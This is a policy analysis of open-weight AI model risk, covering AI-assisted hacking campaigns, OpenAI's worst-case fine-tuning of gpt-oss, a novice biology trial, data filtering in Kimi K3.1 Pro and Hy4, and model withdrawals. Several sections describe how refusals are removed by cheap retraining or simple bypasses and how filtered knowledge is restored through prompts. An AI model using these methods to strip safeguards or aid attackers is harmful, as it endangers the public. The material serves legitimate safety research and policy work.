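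AI clearly increased the pace. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500. He saw this as an increase in the speed and scale of familiar attacks, not necessarily a new form of attack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Vapor Panda was already sophisticated before it had these tools, so the case provides little evidence about how much AI helps beginners.

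Defenders could have stopped at least some of this. In one intrusion the operator gave an agent a 2022 file from a Greek government body's mail server. The agent read officials' email using authentication keys in the file, which the body had probably not replaced in four years. In December Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* linked CrowdStrike's findings to a breach at the Greek foreign ministry, though CrowdStrike had not named the victim. Much of CrowdStrike's advice, listed in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, is ordinary good practice, such as replacing exposed keys and installing updates. That supports the 2024 view that defence is possible. But one operator can now work on many more targets at once, which weakens the protection that organisations slow to replace their keys used to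 have when no hacker had time for them.

None of this shows how much the open weights contributed. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, and nobody outside the group seems to know whether it ran its own copy. Korea JoongAng Daily says only that the group may have done so to save money, which would make sense, since a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

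Attackers also use closed models. In August 2026, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* described a hacking-software company that used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and a group that used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and its cyber guardrails are very weak, whereas those on Western models take much more effort to bypass. Ding and Anderson add that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and adjust their settings.

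The most likely effect of open weights here was to save attackers money and trouble and to protect them from account bans. This adds to the risk, but by less than readers might assume from the headline figure of 200 organisations. The added risk would grow if closed providers became better at catching misuse, because attackers would then have more reason to switch to open models.

### Hugging Face's investigation

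The best-documented case of protection is Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test in July 2026. When closed models blocked the work, the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, says the company used it to analyse the attack and trace abnormal behaviour. Such analysis helps people respond to an attack, but it does not support the headline's claim that the model stopped one. The article is an opinion piece that argues for Chinese open models.

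The protection an open release adds also depends on what the alternatives were. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have used another open model, worked by hand or asked a closed provider to lift its filters. Each would probably have taken longer, and time is short during a break-in. The added protection was therefore that investigators had a capable model they could use immediately, without anyone's permission.

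GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, so the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the very best models. Someone who would withhold only the most dangerous models could still have published GLM-5.2. The case does count against treating closed models as a harmless baseline, because the attackers were closed models under their own developer's supervision.

Comparing the two cases can't settle whether open models help attackers or defenders more, because nobody has an adequate count of either kind of use. Hackers hide what they do, security companies have reasons to publicise the attacks they find, and defenders who use an open model successfully may never mention it.

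### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the danger of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's staff trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to know how capable a skilled attacker could make the model, and whether it would then exceed what other models already offered.

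They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This is a much more demanding test than counting how often the published version refuses harmful requests.

The biology tests compared the retrained model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, often by a small margin. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

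The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, and on simulated company networks all the models scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that cyber training did little to fix, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 in this area, so the study did not directly measure how it compared with other open models as a hacking tool.

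Wallace and colleagues judged that openly releasing OpenAI's model would add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers warned that their estimates were noisy, that their training data and tools were limited, and that most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

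Two choices in the gpt-oss study bias its estimate of added risk in opposite directions. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, which assumes that an attacker can get past all of o3's safeguards. If the safeguards stop even some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than this comparison suggests.

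The study remains one of the more careful public tests of an open-weight model before release. Its conclusion was reasonable for the models of August 2025, but it gives no assurance about the far more capable models published in late 2026.

### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues also warned that many small releases can add up to a large increase in risk, which is the problem behind Özcan and colleagues' complaint about a "moving target."

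Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a test scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, the strongest open model scores 50, and every developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points more than the strongest one already out. If each developer uses the full allowance, the score after n releases is

50 + 3n

and it reaches 80 after ten. At one release every two months that takes 20 months, and no developer has broken the rule.

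A closed-model baseline can also change. In July 2025 OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having "High" capability in biology. If it had compared gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent instead of o3, an open model could have reached the High level without appearing to add anything.

There is a reasonable argument for the moving baseline. If people can already download a model that scores 77, withholding another that scores 77 prevents very little harm and penalises the second developer's users for the first developer's decision. But even if each comparison is correct, small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a result that nobody wanted.

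The defence is weaker when the models differ in cost. By August 2026, TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Moonshot's Kimi K3, although it was more powerful than DeepSeek's models. TeamT5's researchers thought hackers found it too expensive to run. A new model with the same abilities at a tenth of the price could therefore add a lot of risk without raising the highest test score. Wallace and colleagues accept that ease of use might matter, but they measured only test performance.

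### Whether red lines solve the problem

The obvious way to stop the creep is an absolute red line that applies whatever other developers have done. If the line is set at 70 in the invented example, the first six releases pass, with a top score of 68, and the seventh fails at 71.

A score limit is harder to apply with real tests. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results were uncertain by several points, so a model with a true score of 68 might fail while one with 71 might pass. The danger posed by a model with a given score also changes as defences change. If hospitals connect more old machines to the internet, for example, the same model becomes more dangerous. Regulators would therefore have to revise the limit from time to time, and each revision would give developers a chance to argue for raising it.

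A seemingly absolute red line can also depend on a comparison in its definition. OpenAI's High level in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", which means help beyond what beginners would otherwise have had. If the company assumes that beginners already have last year's best open model, its red line rises as open models improve. The definition needs a fixed point of comparison, such as a beginner with ordinary internet access and no AI. DeepSeek's policy combines red lines with levels set by comparison, but it has no numerical limits, so its standards could shift in much the same way.

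The hardest problem is a developer that ignores the red line. Once one company has published a model at 75, stopping at 70 adds little safety, and the other companies' customers will notice what they are missing. A red line solves the problem of many small steps only if nearly every developer able to cross it agrees to stop. If they don't, the next-best rule is probably to compare each release both with the models already available and with those available on a fixed date, so that the total increase stays visible.

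### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

One experiment did use a suitable fixed baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

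The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure.

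Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing techniques such as how to hold a pipette. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work.

This result undercuts the claim that mid-2025 models turned beginners into capable virologists, but it does not show that the models had no effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and far fewer did, so the trial was too small to detect moderate effects. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

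The trial provides even less evidence about open release, because every model in it was closed. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, which brings the conditions closer to those of someone with a downloaded model. But nobody fine-tuned a model for the work, and no third group used an open model. The trial compares AI with no AI, whereas deciding whether to release a model requires comparing open weights with the best alternative an attacker would still have.

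Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, and people have more practice using AI models. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. They were beginners, mostly undergraduates, and a trained biologist with bad intentions would start from a very different position.

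### Rare and very large harms

So far as anyone knows, nobody has started an epidemic with a model's help. That record is some comfort, and statisticians have a simple way of estimating how much. If n similar releases have passed without a catastrophe, the highest chance per release that still fits that record, at the usual 95% confidence, is roughly

3 ÷ n

One hundred releases without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a 3% chance of catastrophe per release. In the earlier invented example, waiting was worthwhile if the chance that a model was dangerous exceeded 0.3%. Ruling out a chance that high from experience alone would take about 1,000 releases without a catastrophe. This calculation assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones.

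The other evidence is limited in the same way. Spies who steal email want to stay hidden, so Vapor Panda's behaviour is weak evidence of how someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would act. A trial in which 77 people used AI can't detect a change that matters for one person in a million. OpenAI's tests cover only tasks that its staff thought of in advance.

This ignorance doesn't by itself favour either side. A catastrophe isn't likely just because the evidence can't rule one out, since the same is true of most new technologies. Researchers can measure whether the obstacles that stop attackers today are still there. Most people fail when they try to obtain materials, work with cells or keep a long project going. A trial could test whether new models, including open ones, help people past each of these obstacles, long before anyone got past them all.

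## Whether a model can be made safe enough to download

People who argue for withholding weights assume that anyone who downloads a dangerous model can use its dangerous abilities. If a developer could keep those abilities out of the weights, it could publish the rest of the model, and much of the conflict between openness and safety would disappear. Developers can attempt this in three ways: by training a model to refuse harmful requests, by trying to make its safeguards survive later training, or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

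All of these methods can be defeated. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them too much work to be worthwhile. A safeguard that took an expert a month to remove would stop most amateurs but no governments. But one expert could remove it once and post the altered model online for amateurs to use.

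### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The developer gives a model already trained on an enormous body of text examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights until it refuses similar requests. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the explanation. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away with little effort, because the extra training doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

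Users can also get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this open-weight model from Moonshot complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when asked using a simple bypass.

Some open-weight models almost never refuse dangerous requests. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which could serve medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

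SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. This is more worrying than any weakness in its refusals, because people can remove the refusals from a downloaded model.

Several developers publish a separate filter that people can run alongside an open model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also published safety models. These filters are useful to a school that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but they don't stop an attacker, who can run the model without them.

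### Making safeguards resist further training

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to train away. In one method, the developer simulates an attack by training a copy of the model on harmful material, looks at how the safeguards failed, and adjusts the original so that the same attack is less effective. Another method, called machine unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, for instance by scrambling the activations that appear when it processes a dangerous topic. Some researchers have taught models false beliefs about hazardous procedures, so that a person who gets past the refusals receives wrong instructions. The false beliefs don't always persist across different questions, and they can distort true beliefs about related subjects.

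Defences against harmful training have been disappointing. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold out for only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Ordinary safety training and unlearning often fail within dozens of steps. The gap is understandable, because inventors tend to prepare for the attacks they have thought of. Most tests also cover only further training, although people can weaken a model's safeguards by altering it in other ways.

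Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Özcan and colleagues also note complaints that these methods either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around. This is probably because dangerous and harmless knowledge are hard to separate in a trained model. Further training soon restores dangerous knowledge that the developer has only lightly suppressed, but removing it more thoroughly also removes some harmless knowledge.

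### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training data avoids having to remove knowledge from a finished model. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that might teach knowledge useful for biological weapons. They used a simple keyword check to find suspicious documents, then examined those with a more thorough classifier. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

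O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as existing defences added after training could withstand. The researchers found no loss in the models' unrelated abilities. Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training because the attacker has to teach the model a subject it never learned, rather than bring out knowledge it already has.

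| Approach | What it changes | Harmful training it has withstood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds | Often only dozens of steps | The knowledge stays in the weights |
| Tamper-resistant training | How easily later training restores an ability | Several hundred steps, when outsiders attack | Stronger versions damage general ability |
| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Up to 10,000 steps, in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests | The user can supply the missing information |

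These figures are only roughly comparable, because steps differ in size and researchers used different attacks. The figure for filtering also comes from the people who designed the filter, and in some past cases outsiders who tested similar claims found smaller effects.

Ten thousand steps is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is six operations per parameter per token, which for this attack gives

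6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A data-centre chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under nine hours, which would cost the attacker about $26 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues also say that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars. The main obstacle would be collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text, and they think it is unclear how much that would hinder attackers. It would probably stop someone who couldn't tell good sources from bad ones, but a trained biologist could do much better.

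An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included relevant material, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A search tool could fetch that material automatically. One unlearning technique helped against this at first, but further training removed the protection.

Filtering still has some value despite that serious limit. Human experts search for information in their own field better than novices do, so a model not trained on a subject might also choose worse sources and miss errors in them. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. A user who has to supply the dangerous text must also find it first. Filtering should therefore protect best against information that is scattered or hard to find, and least against a procedure already written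 up clearly in one place.

Filtering training data seems to give durable protection when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering, but it works less well against toxic language, for more specialised scientific topics, or for making a model refuse requests. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to find it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another failed.

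It is also uncertain whether filtering would work as well on much larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so a small amount of dangerous text that the filter missed might do more damage. They might also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents. Filtering also has to cover many languages, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it means starting again.

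The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues saw no effect on unrelated abilities, but the more relevant harm would be to people in neighbouring fields, such as a vaccine researcher who finds that the model can explain surprisingly little about viruses.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used data filtering in a flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

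Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot's own licence lets people modify and redistribute the model but sets conditions for large businesses.

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered version scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Although Moonshot had tried to remove hacking ability, the filtered version still did better than the previous Kimi model, probably because writing code and planning long tasks are a large part of hacking.

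The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the cyber scores of K3.1 Pro and several rivals in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
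| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | – | 85.7 |

On these figures Moonshot met its aim, since K3.1 Pro scored below all three closed models. But the aim is modest, because an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring can't run Astra privately and so would care more about how K3.1 Pro compares with other downloadable models. It was far ahead of GLM-5.3 on all three tests, though behind DeepSeek's model on the only test with scores for both. K3.1 Pro may well have extended what people can do with a model on their own machines.

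No outsider had verified Moonshot's comparison when it announced the model. Struppek and his colleagues tested whether K3.1 Pro would agree to help, not how much hacking ability the filtering had removed. The closest government test is of the previous model, Kimi K3. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found K3 significantly weaker than the latest frontier models in cyber capabilities. That is reassuring about K3, but K3.1 Pro is stronger, and the two bodies do not seem to have published a similar study of it.

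The model's size may currently protect it more than the filtering does. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 H100 chips. Even a heavily compressed version needs 1.4 terabytes, or 18 chips. Retraining the model takes more memory than running it. The hardware is too expensive for most individuals but not for a well-funded group, and the cost will fall as chips improve.

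### Hy4

Tencent introduced Hy4 on 4 November and published the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify the weights and use them commercially. Tencent also published a system card, as it had promised, which reports its safety tests, including those for cyber and biology.

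Moonshot described removing cyber data in general, but Tencent tried to separate defence from attack. It kept material on repairing flaws and writing proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real, but removed material on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. The boundary is debatable, because an attacker can use proof-of-concept code as a starting point.

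IT之家 reports that two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited Hy4 and found no obvious risk from its offensive abilities. Tencent wanted to release the model, so the audit was not independent, though the laboratories may be competent. Moonshot at least gave a score for an unfiltered version of its model, so readers can see how much difference its precautions made on one test.

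### What defenders lose

Defenders routinely use penetration testing and reverse engineering. They attack their own systems to repair weaknesses before criminals find them, and they take malware apart to learn what it did. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models had blocked its reverse engineering. Hy4 might accept such a task and still do it badly, because Tencent removed the material that would have taught it how.

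A provider can switch off a hosted model's filters for a hospital's security team once it has checked who they are. It can't simply switch on knowledge that was left out of a downloaded model's training data. The team could train the missing material back in or put manuals in the prompt, but attackers could too. Making data filtering harder for attackers to undo therefore also leaves defenders without that knowledge for longer.

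Moonshot's 9.5-point drop doesn't measure this loss, because the test scores successful attacks. Moonshot could measure it by testing the filtered and unfiltered versions on defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in old hospital software and explaining what a piece of malware does. If the filtered version did nearly as well, the filtering would be worthwhile because defenders would lose little. If it did much worse, the filtering would have weakened one of Moonshot's arguments for open weights, that they help more organisations inspect their software, including older systems that get little attention.

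Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the benefit to defenders is very large because systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (The Next Web reports both views).

Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations like hospitals, which often lack the staff to use a new model quickly even when it is free. Delangue's applies to companies like his own, whose engineers used an open model to work on the problem during the incident. Filtering therefore makes a model less useful to skilled defenders to protect slower ones. A developer could reduce this loss by publishing the filtered model and hosting the unfiltered one for vetted security teams, but those teams would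 again depend on the developer's permission.

### Publishing only part of a model

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards could also withhold part of the model. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) on their own machines, and the developer runs the rest. The developer can then watch for misuse and end a user's access.

Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part of a small model, and Casper and colleagues say nobody yet understands how much a developer would have to hide in a large one. The machines running the hidden and released parts also have to exchange messages for every token, which slows the model down.

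Another option is to make a model run only on approved, secure chips, but small organisations may not be able to afford them. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares each prompt. Current methods for this are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Hy4 has 770 billion. Casper and colleagues treat all three options as possible steps before a full release. None gives users the independence of an ordinary download, so a laboratory with confidential records and no internet connection would gain little from a split model.

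### How rarely developers test for tampering

Developers need to test any safeguard they choose against attempts to remove it, but few report doing so. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), argues that most evaluation practices were built for closed models and miss risks peculiar to open weights. It sets out four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and applies them to 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

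Casper and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after harmful retraining. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent. Developers may also have taken precautions they didn't write about, but customers and regulators can't rely on unpublished tests.

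Testing may be improving. Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study before releasing Inkling, and DeepSeek plans to test models without service-layer safeguards, such as external filters. Removing those safeguards is the easier part of a realistic test, which also has to include retraining the model. Researchers have no standard for how much retraining to do or what data to use. Results can change greatly with the tester's choice of settings and examples, so a developer could pass by choosing a weak attack. Hugging Face and similar sites face the same problem with thousands of altered models, which nobody can yet test cheaply.

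Moonshot and Tencent offered their models as hosted services before publishing the weights, which gave outsiders a chance to find problems while the companies could still withhold them. The gap was about 11 days for K3.1 Pro and 16 for Hy4. Both periods are short for a serious evaluation, and ordinary hosted access would not have let outsiders retrain the models. Struppek and his colleagues published their findings on K3.1 Pro on 9 November, five days after the weights came out.

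Outsiders also have no easy way to confirm that a company filtered its data as it claims. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that it excluded certain material from training, without revealing the rest of its data. But this currently takes too much computing for a large model trained on trillions of data points. A more practical check is to train the model on the excluded material and measure how quickly the dangerous abilities return. Anyone with enough chips can now do this to K3.1 Pro or Hy4, but a bad result could have stopped the release only if testers had received the weights beforehand.

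## Whether withholding or withdrawing a model limits its spread

A developer that discovers a danger in its model can withhold the weights or, if it has already published them, take them down. Advocates of openness doubt that either does much good, since copies survive a withdrawal and rivals soon publish models comparable to the one withheld. They are largely right about withdrawal, but the value of withholding is harder to judge because it depends on how long rivals take and what defenders do in the meantime.

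### How a developer withdraws a model

To withdraw a model, the developer first deletes the files from its page on a host such as Hugging Face. This stops downloads from that page and breaks programs that fetch the model from it, until their users find another source. It doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

The developer can then write to other sites that carry copies. If its licence did not allow people to share the weights, it can send copyright notices, though lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. If the licence did allow sharing, the people who posted the copies have permission, and the developer must rely on the host's own rules, which may not cover the case. BitTorrent users download files directly from one another's computers, so no single host can remove them.

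Changing the licence helps only with future versions. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Tencent chose for Hy4, describes its permissions as perpetual and irrevocable, so anyone who received a model under it can keep using and sharing that model if they follow the terms. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore needs a stricter licence from the start, and even that won't stop people who are willing to break it.

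Derived models are the hardest to remove. When someone fine-tunes or compresses a model, the result keeps most of what the original learned, but it is a different file and often has a different name. A host can find exact copies by comparing checksums, but to find derived models it would have to read thousands of descriptions or compare the weights.

### Withdrawals since 2023

In all of the best-known cases, people could still get the model or something very similar, though the cases differed in why and how quickly anyone acted.

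| Case | Reason | How soon | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The weights leaked beyond approved researchers | Meta sent notices within weeks of the leak | BitTorrent copies and derived models |
| Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024 | Its team had missed a required test for toxic output | About a day after publication | Copies on other people's pages |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | None given publicly | 22 months after publication | Copies and many derived image generators |
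| Largest version of Microsoft's VibeVoice, 2025 | Misuse | Less than two weeks after publication | A mirror under the original licence |
| Google's Gemma on the AI Studio website, 2025 | It invented an accusation against a US senator | Days after she complained | The weights, and access through an API |
| An altered model on Hugging Face, 2026 | None given; the uploader advertised it for cyberattacks | Unknown | Similar models, some from the same uploader |

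Microsoft's quick withdrawal of VibeVoice made little difference to its availability. The model, which turns text into lifelike speech, was published on 25 August 2025. In early September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It also deleted the largest version of the model, but somebody had uploaded a copy a day earlier, according to *vibevoice-models*, a Hugging Face page that still offers it. The page lists the MIT licence as still in force, and its owner says the copy still has the spoken disclaimer and hidden watermark Microsoft built into the model.

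Runway left Stable Diffusion 1.5 online until August 2024, eight months after Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse images in its training dataset and called for people to stop distributing the model where feasible. By then, users had built many image generators on it. Removing the model earlier might have prevented some of these, but it would not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

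LLaMA's strict licence had some effect on people who wanted to obey it, but others ignored it and shared the model on BitTorrent. The academics who built the chatbot Vicuna on LLaMA at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users needed a copy of LLaMA to assemble the chatbot.

Google's removal of Gemma from a public website was a narrower step and probably a more successful one. The complaint was that the model made things up on that site, and removing it fixed the problem without affecting developers who had built products on the weights.

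### What withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawal mainly reduces casual use. Many people download a model from its official page or use an app that does, and some of them will not look for a copy elsewhere. Cloud companies and firms with legal departments also have reason to drop a model its developer has withdrawn. After a public withdrawal, they can hardly claim they didn't know about the problem, which could count against them in a lawsuit even if the licence still permits use.

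A withdrawn model also gets no further updates from its developer. This makes it less useful for hacking fairly soon, because defenders improve and the model doesn't. The lack of updates matters much less for fake images and voices. A voice generator from 2025 only has to convince the person on the phone, and it will probably still be able to in 2030.

Hosts can add to these effects, because they decide which copies are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site has thousands of models whose safeguards someone has removed. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for either purpose, so the company has a lot of discretion. In early October it took down one altered model that its uploader had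 advertised for offensive hacking, but it left others up and did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished models to everyone. That seems right. If Hugging Face removed all the models stripped of safeguards, skilled attackers would need an afternoon to make their own, while beginners would have to find another site that offered them. Hugging Face would also have to decide what to do about researchers who use such models to study how refusals work.

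### How far open models trail closed ones

When a developer withholds weights from the start, no copies circulate unless somebody steals them. The usual objection is that another developer will soon publish an equivalent model. Several groups have measured this delay by comparing open models with earlier closed ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. To measure the lag on each day, it took the strongest open model available and counted the days back to the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would have raised the average to six months.

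The true gap may be longer, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch AI cannot score them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked only at hacking. AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or taking software apart. On these tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.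 For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used few networks and nobody was defending them. The testers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated them. But two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its performance is little evidence of how soon open models would repeat them.

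Other estimates fall in a similar range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months from 291 hacking tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, finding that GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on an index of general ability. This figure can mislead because the best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

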